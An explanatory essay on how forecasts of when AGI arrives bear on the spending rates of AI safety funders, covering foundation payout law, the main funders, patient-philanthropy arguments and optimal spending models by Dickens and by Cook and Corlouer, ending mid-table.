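# AGI timeline forecasts and how fast AI safety funders spend

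## What it means to spend down a fund, and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Governments and AI companies pay for some of it, and a small number of wealthy donors pay for much of the rest. Each donor has to decide how much to give this year and how much to keep invested for later. The choice depends partly on when the donor expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A donor who thinks AGI is four years away has little reason to plan grants for the 2040s, while one who expects it in thirty years has time to let the money grow. Some of these donors also pay researchers to forecast AGI, so they may influence the forecasts as well as respond to them.

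### How a fund grows or empties

Take a fund with $1 billion that earns 7% a year after inflation and makes its grants on the last day of each year. Its assets follow one rule:

next year's assets = this year's assets × 1.07 − this year's grants

In the first year the fund earns $70 million. If it gives away $50 million, it ends the year with $1.02 billion and earns slightly more the next year. A fund that gives away less than it earns can continue forever without drawing on its original assets. If it gives away exactly $70 million a year, its assets stay level. If it gives away more, it shrinks and earns less each year, and if the grants stay the same size, the money eventually runs out.

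The spending rate is the share of a fund's assets that it gives away in a year. Four policies for the same $1 billion give these results:

| Grants each year | Total given in ten years | Assets after five years | Assets after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of assets | $547 million | $1,104 million | $1,219 million |
| $70 million | $700 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 20% of assets | $1,156 million | $498 million | $248 million |
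| $142.4 million | $1,424 million | $584 million | $0 |

The last row shows a spend-down, in which the fund gives away everything by a set date, here in ten years. Some donors instead set the limit at their own lifetimes. For a fund with assets A and return r, the equal yearly grant that empties it in n years is rA / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). With $1 billion at 7%, that is $244 million a year for a five-year spend-down, $142 million for ten years, $94 million for twenty and $75 million for forty. A forty-year spend-down therefore pays out only $5 million a year more than a fund designed to last forever, so a young couple who promise to give everything away before they die have not yet committed to giving quickly.

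Actual returns are far less steady, especially when a fortune consists of shares in one company. A fund that gives away 20% of its assets in a year when its shares rise by 40% ends the year larger than it began.

Grantmakers rarely start by choosing a spending rate, though. They judge which proposals are good enough to fund, and their funding bar is the lowest expected good per dollar they will accept. Suppose a funder has $60 million of proposals that would do 10 units of good per dollar, $80 million that would do 6 and $200 million that would do 3. With a bar of 5 it gives $140 million, and with a bar of 2 it gives $340 million, so in this simple case lowering the bar is the same as raising the spending rate.

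Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has applied this idea across causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). An extra dollar should do about as much good in any of its programmes, and if it does not, money should move to where it does more. A funder can apply the same test across years by comparing the last dollar it spends now with a dollar it saves, invests and spends later. The arrival of AGI in between could change what the later dollar is worth. The letter adds that many of the organisation's best grants were far above the bar but became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the grantee themselves. Lowering the bar does not create proposals of that sort.

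### What the law requires

US law sets a minimum pace of spending for private foundations, the usual vehicle for a family fortune. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the tax code, the minimum starts from 5% of the net market value of the assets a foundation does not use directly for its charitable work. A foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the missing amount, and a further 100% tax if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. Not all of the 5% has to reach working charities. Operating costs can count towards it, as Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds* points out, and so can money that the foundation moves into a donor-advised fund.

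The rule does not require foundations to spend down. A foundation that earns 7% and pays out 5% grows by 2% a year, as in the first row of the table. The rule also allows faster spending, and a foundation that gives more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years and count it against later minimums. Foundations as a group distribute about 8% of their assets, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022).

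A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives money irrevocably, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants, which the sponsor nearly always makes. PolicyRisk lists no minimum payout for these accounts, so donors can take the deduction in the year they sell a large number of shares without deciding when to recommend grants.

On average, the accounts pay out much faster than foundations do, as their defenders say. The Congressional Research Service gives a rate of 23.8% for the 2020 fiscal year. But in a study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations, 57% distributed less than 5% in 2020, and 35% made no grants. A larger study found a similar pattern, but neither covered the big national sponsors, which hold most of the money.

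The 23.8% also depends on the denominator. It is grants divided by assets at the start of the year, a method that makes the payout rate of a fast-growing fund look higher. The economist James Andreoni and the law professor Ray Madoff prefer to divide by year-end assets plus grants, which lowers the 2020 figure to 17.8%. For fortunes built on AI shares, the gap between the two measures can be very large, as the OpenAI Foundation's accounts show below.

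### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. People usually quote its median, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Two forecasts with the same median can still differ on most of what a funder needs to know.

Suppose two forecasts both have a median of ten years from now. One assumes a constant hazard rate of about 6.7% a year, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The other assumes that AGI needs roughly a decade more work, and its arrival dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years.

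| When AGI arrives | Constant hazard | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 29% | 5% |
| 5 to 10 years | 21% | 45% |
| 10 to 15 years | 15% | 45% |
| After 15 years | 35% | 5% |

Five years into the ten-year spend-down, the fund still holds $584 million, more than half of the original sum. Under the constant hazard, there is a 29% chance that AGI has arrived by then, compared with 5% under the bell curve. The constant hazard also leaves a 35% chance that AGI has still not arrived five years after the fund closes. A funder told only "ten years" cannot know which distribution the forecast has. A wide one gives it reasons both to spend quickly and to hold money back, while a narrow one comes closer to giving a date to plan for.

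Some forecasts give the probability of AI arriving by a certain date instead of a median date. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient Giving was then called), put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy's forecasts use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, quotes the estimate as an early judgement that has held up well. Someone could accept that estimate and still think that transformative AI will more likely than not arrive after 2100. The organisation made AI a priority anyway. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, described the reasoning to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, as a bet on an outcome of low probability and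 very large consequences. For a funder who reasons like that, the chance that transformative AI arrives early can matter more than the median date.

### The main funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. In *A Letter From Our Founders*, they say they have given more than $5 billion so far and promise to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving does the research and recommends the grants. According to the EA Forum's short history, Coefficient Giving began in 2011 as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became an independent organisation in 2017. It took its current name in November 2025.

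The two are legally separate, but Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplies most of its money. Other donors provided about 15% of the money in 2024 and more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Its causes include AI, global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness.

Coefficient Giving advises on the pace of giving, but the couple own the money. In March 2025 Berger wrote that a "central (and open) question" was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as timelines shortened. Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate". They say they plan to spend the money within their lifetimes, so the arithmetic above suggests that this rate need not be very high.

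Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each evaluator enters a curve for every applicant showing how much good further money would do as the grant grows. Tallinn enters similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, software combines the curves, and he can adjust the result. This is a funding bar that explicitly includes diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra dollar to achieve less than the one before. The 2025 round ended at $34.3 million, well above the advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. For 2026, SFF expects $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

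Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed the FTX Future Fund, which was for a few months one of the field's most important new sources of money. It opened in February 2022, and its staff resigned that November as the exchange collapsed. Grantees who had planned around its money learned that they couldn't rely on a funder's spending rate if the assets behind it disappeared.

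The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its grants go to disease research as well as to reducing the harms of AI. The foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI equity and rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun that year with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million. It therefore spent about 290% of its opening assets, or about 0.02% of its closing assets, and neither figure is much evidence of its intentions.

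In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation had pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. By December the foundation had approved commitments of that size in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The 5% payout rule for private foundations would require more than $8 billion a year, but it does not apply because the foundation is a public charity despite its name, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it kept that status after the company's restructuring in October 2025.

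Donors from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, are a looser group with no common foundation. Berger told Smith that nobody could predict how much they would give through Coefficient Giving because they are "just [a] bunch of individuals". Much of their wealth was still hard to turn into grants when the interview appeared in September 2026, because Anthropic had not yet listed its shares on a stock market.

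### Beliefs and money

These funders' beliefs about AGI dates may affect how fast they give, and their giving may also shape those beliefs. The timing of Coefficient Giving's spending suggests the first effect. Berger raised the question of faster spending in March 2025, and total giving rose by more than 50% that year. In his March 2026 letter, he admitted that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much better than he had. But the increase covered every cause, and he also credited cuts in government aid, new technologies and years of hiring, so the timing is weak evidence that changed forecasts caused the increase.

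AI safety funders also finance many of the forecasters. Open Philanthropy supported Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and projects AI progress. Tallinn's 2025 funding round included recommendations of about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI development, and $750,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. When many of the experts a funder consults share its view of when AGI will arrive, some of that agreement may come from people whose work it chose to support. Such funding doesn't make a forecast wrong, and funders can have good reasons to pay for better forecasts.

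## The case for waiting and the case for giving now

Patient giving means investing money now to give more later. The idea starts from compound interest. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the economist most closely associated with the idea, gives the example of $1,000 invested in the stock market at 5% a year. It grows to more than $125,000 after a century and about $17 million after two.

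The possibility of AGI arriving first can cancel that gain. Suppose that money becomes useless on the day AGI arrives and that the hazard rate is constant. If the median forecast for AGI is thirty years away, there is a 10% chance that it has still not arrived after a century, so the expected gift is about $13,000. If the median is ten years, that chance falls to about 0.1% and the expected gift to about $130, much less than the original $1,000. The break-even median is about fourteen years, where the hazard rate equals the 5% return.

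### What a donor gains and loses by waiting

Investment returns get most of the attention in this debate, perhaps because they are easy to quantify. MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, suspects that they matter least. Thirty years at 7% multiplies a gift by about 7.5, but the options a donor chooses between can differ by far more. MacAskill gives figures of about $3,500 to save a life with malaria bednets and about $7 million for the US government to save one at home. A donor who expects to discover an option that much better has a good reason to wait.

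Donors can learn much of this without giving this year, since researchers and charity evaluators publish their results anyway. But a donor sometimes has to pay for the research, or keep a young organisation going until it has results. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) advises donors to delay while knowledge is still growing, but also finds that the best schedule beats a constant spending rate by only 19% to 29%, depending on the cause, which is a small gain next to the differences between charities.

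Waiting can do more good than giving now, even when opportunities are getting worse on average. In one of MacAskill's examples, the best grant available today does 1 unit of good. Each year there is a 10% chance that a grant worth 2 units appears, and if none does, the best available grant loses 20% of its value. After seven years there is a 52% chance that the better grant has appeared, so a donor who waits for it can expect to do 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 units of good. MacAskill calls this strategy "watch then pounce".

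The example leaves out AGI. If money is useless after AGI arrives, a donor who waits as long as it takes for a better grant can expect 1.16 units if the median forecast puts AGI ten years away, but only 0.80 if it puts AGI five years away. If the median is less than about seven years away, it is better to fund the grant available today.

Donors also tend to fund the cheapest ways to do good first. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.6 billion in today's money, and polio has proved harder and more expensive. MacAskill expects costs to rise similarly in any cause that attracts more money, and thinks donors should give earlier if they expect a lot of new money from people who share their values.

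Donors' values may change too. MacAskill would trust a future self who had changed through careful reflection, but not one who grew rich and then decided that rich people owe very little. A donor-advised fund protects against only part of this risk, because the donor can still change which charities get the money.

### When other donors are in a hurry

Trammell's argument for patience depends on what other donors do. Suppose impatient donors will give a cause $100 million a year for ten years and then run out of money. A patient donor with $10 million could add a tenth to this year's total. Invested at 5% a year, the same money would grow to about $16 million by the eleventh year, when nobody else would be giving. If each extra dollar given in a year does less good than the last, the money would probably do much more good then.

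Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that under standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A donor is "patient" in this sense if they don't care less about people's welfare merely because those people live later. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest settings patient donors give nothing early on and impatient donors give nothing later. Impatient donors have a first-mover advantage because they can spend on the years they care about and leave the rest to patient donors. A patient donor still gains by waiting, and the relative gain typically grows without limit as that donor's share of the money shrinks. Legal minimums such as the 5% payout rule for private foundations hinder this strategy, and Trammell applies the results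 to the debate over such rules.

A funder who hurries because AGI may arrive soon differs from Trammell's impatient donors. Such a funder may care about future people as much as anyone, and if the forecast is right, a patient donor should hurry too. Trammell's model is more useful when funders disagree about timelines. If most of the money in a field belongs to people whose median forecast for AGI is five years away, a funder with a thirty-year median could hold some money back until the others have spent theirs. That money would matter most if AGI came late.

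Patient giving can require a donor to accept a high chance of achieving nothing. In the discussion under the forum post *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell says that a donor following one such policy would "probably never make it", although the policy has the highest expected value. Trammell also accepts that patient giving is a bad idea if ethics permits people to care less about later generations.

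Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that a donor who invests money for poor people instead of giving it to them now may override their choice. If they received $10 billion in cash, they could invest it themselves at 7% and own $8.68 trillion by 2126, but they might rather spend it now. A defender of patience can answer that the recipients' descendants count too, and that people often save less for their descendants than an impartial donor would. The objection is weaker in AI safety, where there is usually no recipient who could choose to invest the money instead.

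Another difficulty is that a grant can itself be an investment. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that the argument for patience favours investing over spending, but denies that it applies directly to donors who want to improve the long-term future. MacAskill gives the example of Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. Its lowest estimate is that each dollar it receives leads to $6 for the charities it recommends. Some of the people it recruits then donate to it, which pays for more recruiting. Similarly, funding a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers reduces a fund's assets but can add to what the field can do later, so a high spending rate doesn't always mean the funder is impatient.

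### The standard formula

Economists have a standard way to combine some of these considerations, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a nation should save. It needs three numbers:

- r is the fund's yearly return after inflation.
- δ is the yearly discount on later giving. It includes the AGI hazard rate and any other risk that the money will come to nothing, as well as any lower weight that the donor puts on later welfare.
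- η is the curvature of returns, or how fast they diminish. With η = 1, doubling a year's spending halves the good that the next dollar does. With η = 2, doubling cuts it to a quarter, and with η = 0.5 to about 70%.

The best policy is then to give away a constant share of the fund each year:

spending rate = [δ − (1 − η)r] / η

The formula comes from comparing a dollar granted this year with one held until next year. The held dollar earns r, but there is a chance δ that it does no good. Moving dollars to next year does more good until next year's grants are so much larger than this year's that diminishing returns cancel the gain. That happens when grants grow by (r − δ)/η a year. A fund that gives away a share s each year grows at r − s, and its grants grow at the same rate. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/η and solving for s gives the formula.

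If the hazard rate is constant and the median is T years away, the annual hazard rate is ln 2/T, or about 0.693/T. The table assumes a 5% return and no discounting except for AGI.

| Median for AGI | Hazard rate | Spending rate, η = 0.5 | Spending rate, η = 1 | Spending rate, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | wait | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
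| 5 years | 13.9% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 9.4% |

When η = 1, the spending rate equals the hazard rate and doesn't depend on the return. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also lets the donor afford larger grants every year, and the two effects cancel.

These spending rates are lower than many people would guess. A $1 billion fund with a ten-year median and η = 1 gives about $69 million in its first year. If it earns 7% a year, it can give that amount every year indefinitely. With a five-year median, it gives $139 million in its first year, slightly less than the yearly grant in a ten-year spend-down at 7%. A constant hazard with a five-year median still leaves a 25% chance that AGI has not arrived after ten years, so the funder has to keep some money for that case.

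In the case marked "wait", returns diminish slowly (η = 0.5), and the formula gives a spending rate of −0.4%, which is impossible because a fund can't give away a negative amount. With this η, the good done in a year rises with the square root of the money spent. A donor who delays the whole programme by a year can make every grant 5% larger, which does about 2.5% more good, while the chance that AGI arrives first reduces the expected good by about 2.3%. The delay is therefore worthwhile, and the same is true every following year, so the model has no best plan. A real donor would stop waiting for some reason outside the model, such as a promise to give within a lifetime. The spending rate turns positive once the hazard passes 2.5%, which corresponds to a median time to AGI of about 28 years.

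At a hazard of 5%, all three curvatures give a spending rate of 5%. At higher hazards, when AGI is likely to come sooner, a funder whose returns diminish quickly spends less than the others, because making large grants over just a few years would do little extra good. At lower hazards, the same funder spends more than the others rather than save for huge grants decades from now.

Few funders can say what their η is. According to a comment under *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, Open Philanthropy used a logarithmic curve, which means η = 1, and GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59. The comment is about global health and cash transfers, where the curve describes how much less an extra dollar of income helps a richer person. An AI safety funder needs a curve that describes how much less the next grant achieves when the field already has more money, and that curve may have a different shape.

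### If money still matters after AGI

The formula's strongest assumption is that money is worthless after AGI. That might be true if AGI killed everyone or made everything so abundant that donations had no use, but there are many possibilities in between. If AGI left money about as useful as before in half of all cases, only about half of the hazard would belong in δ. A ten-year median with η = 1 would then give roughly 3.5% a year instead of 6.9%. A funder therefore needs to estimate how useful money will be after AGI as well as when AGI will arrive, and a mistake about the former can change the result as much as halving or doubling the median.

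The formula also assumes that the hazard never changes and that one donor, or a group acting together, controls all the money. It further assumes that each year's grants produce their benefits that same year, which describes research poorly. Models that track stocks of research and influence drop this last assumption.

### AGI and interest rates

Expectations of AGI could also change r, the return the fund earns while it waits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives, whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Expecting to die also removes the reason to save, so either expectation means borrowers have to offer lenders higher rates. The paper supports the argument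 about growth with data from inflation-linked bonds and with inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and finds that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) observed that thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

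In the formula, a higher interest rate doesn't change the spending rate of a donor with η = 1. For other donors, it can raise or lower spending, depending on η. Suppose the median forecast for AGI is ten years away, and market returns reflect that forecast, with the whole 6.9% hazard added to an ordinary 5%. With η = 2, the spending rate rises from 6.0% to 9.4%. With η = 0.5, it falls from 8.9% to 1.9%, because the higher return compensates the donor for the risk of waiting. A donor who expects AGI sooner than market returns imply gets no such compensation. That donor might even borrow at the market's low rate to give more now, an option MacAskill takes seriously.

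*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a case where the formula's strongest assumption fails completely. In the model, AI takes over all human labour, and each household gets a share of the AI labour according to its wealth on the day the technology arrives. Households therefore save more beforehand to get a larger share. When the shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The extra saving also lowers the return on productive capital, so a fund's earnings would depend on which assets it holds. Money is worth more after AGI in this model, at least to a donor who still has something to fund.

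The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new products that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable even in a much richer world, and people would still have a reason to save.

So far, bond yields have moved in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which leading AI companies released major models. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier.

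In the simplest economic model, this would mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that are consistent with faster growth. AI profits may go to wealthy people who put much of the money into safe bonds, or good news about AI may make US government debt look safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right. A funder therefore has little basis for assuming a much higher return because AGI is near. If η is close to 1, that assumption would hardly affect the spending rate anyway.

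### Giving extra weight to early AGI

The formula treats all of a year's grants alike, but a grant can be much more useful if AGI comes in five years than in forty, or the reverse. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers how to divide AI safety work between two scenarios: AI arriving "soon", within twenty years of 2015, and AI arriving "later", in the fifty years after that. The paper assumes that "later" is much more likely, but still finds a case for work aimed at AI arriving "soon".

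One reason is that it is easier to see what will help with a problem that is coming soon. Work aimed at AI systems forty years away may address designs that nobody builds. The other reason is that a problem that comes early will get less total work, because there is less time for it. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same chance, and one more researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 1,000 researcher-years as on one that will get 10,000.

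The value of extra work on the early problem, relative to extra work on the later one, is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of them from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early problem, relative to the later one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
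| Total work the later problem will get, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so an extra dollar or hour does about three times as much good on the early problem as on the later one, even though AI is four to five times as likely to come later. With the other two medians unchanged, early work stays ahead until the probability of AI soon falls to about one fifteenth of the probability of AI later. A funder can therefore pay for work that assumes short timelines while believing that AI will probably come later. Staff at Open Philanthropy reportedly reasoned this way. A funder's choice of projects is thus a poor guide to its median date for AGI.

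The calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows exponentially and a 1% boost today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. Under that assumption, the larger total of future work on the later problem no longer counts against it. The comparison depends instead on how much work people have already done, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the true answer is between the two results and concludes only that the two kinds of work have similar value, with a weak case for more attention to AI arriving soon.

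The estimates can't support much more than that, because only five people estimated the relevance of the work and the total amounts, and they disagreed widely. If the probability ratio stays at 0.22, the lowest value of each of the other ratios puts the later problem ahead by more than six to one, while the highest values put the early problem ahead by about twenty to one.

One objection to leaning towards early AGI is that some work is useful only if AGI comes late. Persuading students to choose careers in AI safety, or building up an academic field, may take decades to show results. Cotton-Barratt, following the philosopher Toby Ord, thinks such work is best when there is plenty of time. If every funder leans towards early AGI, nobody may pay for it. The later problem would then not get ten times as much work, though the case for leaning early rests largely on expecting that it will. The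 argument for leaning early therefore works best for one funder deciding what to add to what others are doing, and it weakens as more funders follow it.

The logarithmic curve may also be wrong for the early problem, because it implies that the first few years of work are the most valuable. If making AI safe takes at least fifteen years of consecutive research, extra work achieves almost nothing with only five years left. Cotton-Barratt intends the curve only for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain, and would model the difficulty directly where people know more about it.

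Cotton-Barratt also raises a risk to the field's reputation. If many people work as though AI is coming soon and it doesn't come, the public may stop listening before the danger arrives. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the field can guard against this, for instance by not conveying more confidence in an early date than it has. There is also pressure in the other direction, because people hate to look silly and few will spend twenty years on a problem that will probably turn out not to have been urgent.

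The estimates date from 2015, and the "soon" period ends in 2035. A funder using the argument now would need new numbers for every ratio. Shorter timelines make early AGI more likely, which favours early work. But they also attract more money and people to that work, so each further grant adds less.

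## Spending schedules calculated for an uncertain AGI date

Most of the benefit of AI safety work comes in later years, which the simple spending-rate formula leaves out. If researchers find a way in 2026 to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users, the method can help whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040, as long as it still works on the systems of that time. A funder who wants AGI to go well therefore cares how much useful research exists when AGI arrives, and how much influence safety-minded people have by then over whoever builds it. Economists call totals like these, which build up over time, stocks.

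Modelling stocks produces the same schedule as the simple formula if research never goes out of date and every extra unit of it raises the chance of a good outcome equally. Research finished this year then helps at any later arrival date, so its expected value is proportional to the chance that AGI has not arrived yet, which is the weight the simple formula gives each year's grants. The schedules differ if research goes out of date, influence gets harder to buy, or success requires some minimum amount of work. They also differ when the hazard rate changes over time, as it does in most forecasts.

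### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should time their giving, built a small model in which all AI safety donors act as one. They start with a fixed sum. Making AGI safe takes a certain amount of research, and nobody knows how much. If the donors have paid for enough by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can spend what is left on other good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. The donors look for the schedule with the highest average, over all possible AGI dates, of

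chance that the research is sufficient × log(money left)

In the model, the AGI date and the amount of research required both follow log-normal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. These distributions have long tails, so a forecaster with a median of thirty years can still find three hundred years plausible. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. To keep the computation manageable, it lets donors make decisions only once a decade and ignores everything after two centuries.

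| Median for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| About 2050 | 3% a year at its peak |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In general, the donors save everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. They start spending a few decades before the median date and slow down if that date passes without AGI. They slow down because, under a log-normal forecast, a long wait without AGI is a sign that the rest of the wait will be long too.

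These rates would be higher if the model placed no value on leftover money. Dickens first tried a version in which the donors cared only about avoiding extinction. Shorter timelines still called for faster spending, but the donors spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, and under some conditions all of it. Dickens worried that this made the question trivial, since donors who have no other use for their money will obviously spend heavily on research.

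The weight given to leftover money depends on the unit the model uses. Extinction scores zero and survival scores the logarithm of the money left, so the logarithm has to measure both how much better survival is than extinction and how useful money is. Suppose $4 billion is left. If the model counts in millions, losing half of it lowers the score by 8%. If it counts in billions, the same loss lowers the score by half, which gives donors far more reason to hold on to their money. The 5% peak therefore partly reflects a judgement about how much a surviving world would need philanthropy.

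The assumption that money becomes research instantly is also doubtful, because people have to learn the field first. When a reader asked about this, Dickens tried treating the resource as labour, which the field can use either for research or for recruiting and training more people. With a 2050 median, a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training, and a current workforce of 1% of what the problem requires, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The field could therefore spend a lot of money before 2050 and still produce no research.

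### Cook and Corlouer's equations

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the most detailed published model of the problem. In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models that the funder can use. Influence is the funder's say in how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy.

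The first equation describes the money, M. It grows at a rate r and shrinks by whatever the funder spends on research (x_R) and influence (x_I):

yearly change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

The fund starts in 2022 with $4 billion. Its growth rate starts at 20%, roughly how fast Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's money had grown since 2015, and then falls towards 8.5%, a historical return on US shares. Effective altruists try to give in the ways that do the most good, and several of the main AI safety funders have ties to the movement.

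The stock of research, R, grows with spending and slowly goes out of date:

yearly change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. It corresponds to a curvature of 0.7 in the simple formula, where curvature is one minus the exponent. The full equation can also account for research becoming cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, but the standard inputs turn this effect off.

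Influence, I, follows a similar rule with less favourable numbers:

yearly change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Doubling the spending buys only 15% more influence. Existing influence makes further influence cheaper, since people listen to those they already trust. But influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may fall behind and new ones may appear. The factor c accounts for competition from everyone else who wants to shape AI. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and assume that it eventually falls to 0.02, at which point a dollar would buy a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.

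The two stocks combine into a single number called preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

This function gives a higher preparedness for having both research and influence. With 100 units of each, preparedness is 100. With 200 units of research and no influence, it is only 36, and with 200 units of influence and no research, it is 9. Cook and Corlouer regard AI safety as mainly a technical problem, but they think nobody can solve it in practice without influencing the companies.

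Preparedness then determines the chance that AGI goes well, Q:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

(The paper's technical description omits the "1 /", but the simplified version of the model includes it.) S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped, so each extra unit of preparedness helps more than the one before until the chance reaches 50%, and less after that. The early phase of increasing returns, which a charity with steadily diminishing returns lacks, is the main reason this model can favour saving up for a larger effort.

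The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over the AGI forecast, p(t), with a discount of 2% a year:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The discount rate reflects the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless, and it can also include the chance that somebody else solves the problem first. At this rate, AGI going well in 2100 counts for 21% as much as it would in 2022.

On the best schedule, an extra dollar would add the same amount to U whether it went to research, influence or savings. No simple formula gives that schedule, so Cook and Corlouer search for it numerically. They warn that the search doesn't always find it.

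### Results by date and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer tried three levels of difficulty and three log-normal forecasts, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, 23% and 9%. The difficulty depends on how likely success would have been if AGI had arrived in 2022, and on the steepness l. Together these determine how much more preparedness the funder needs for a 50% chance of success. The last three columns show the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

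| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Extra preparedness for a 50% chance | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
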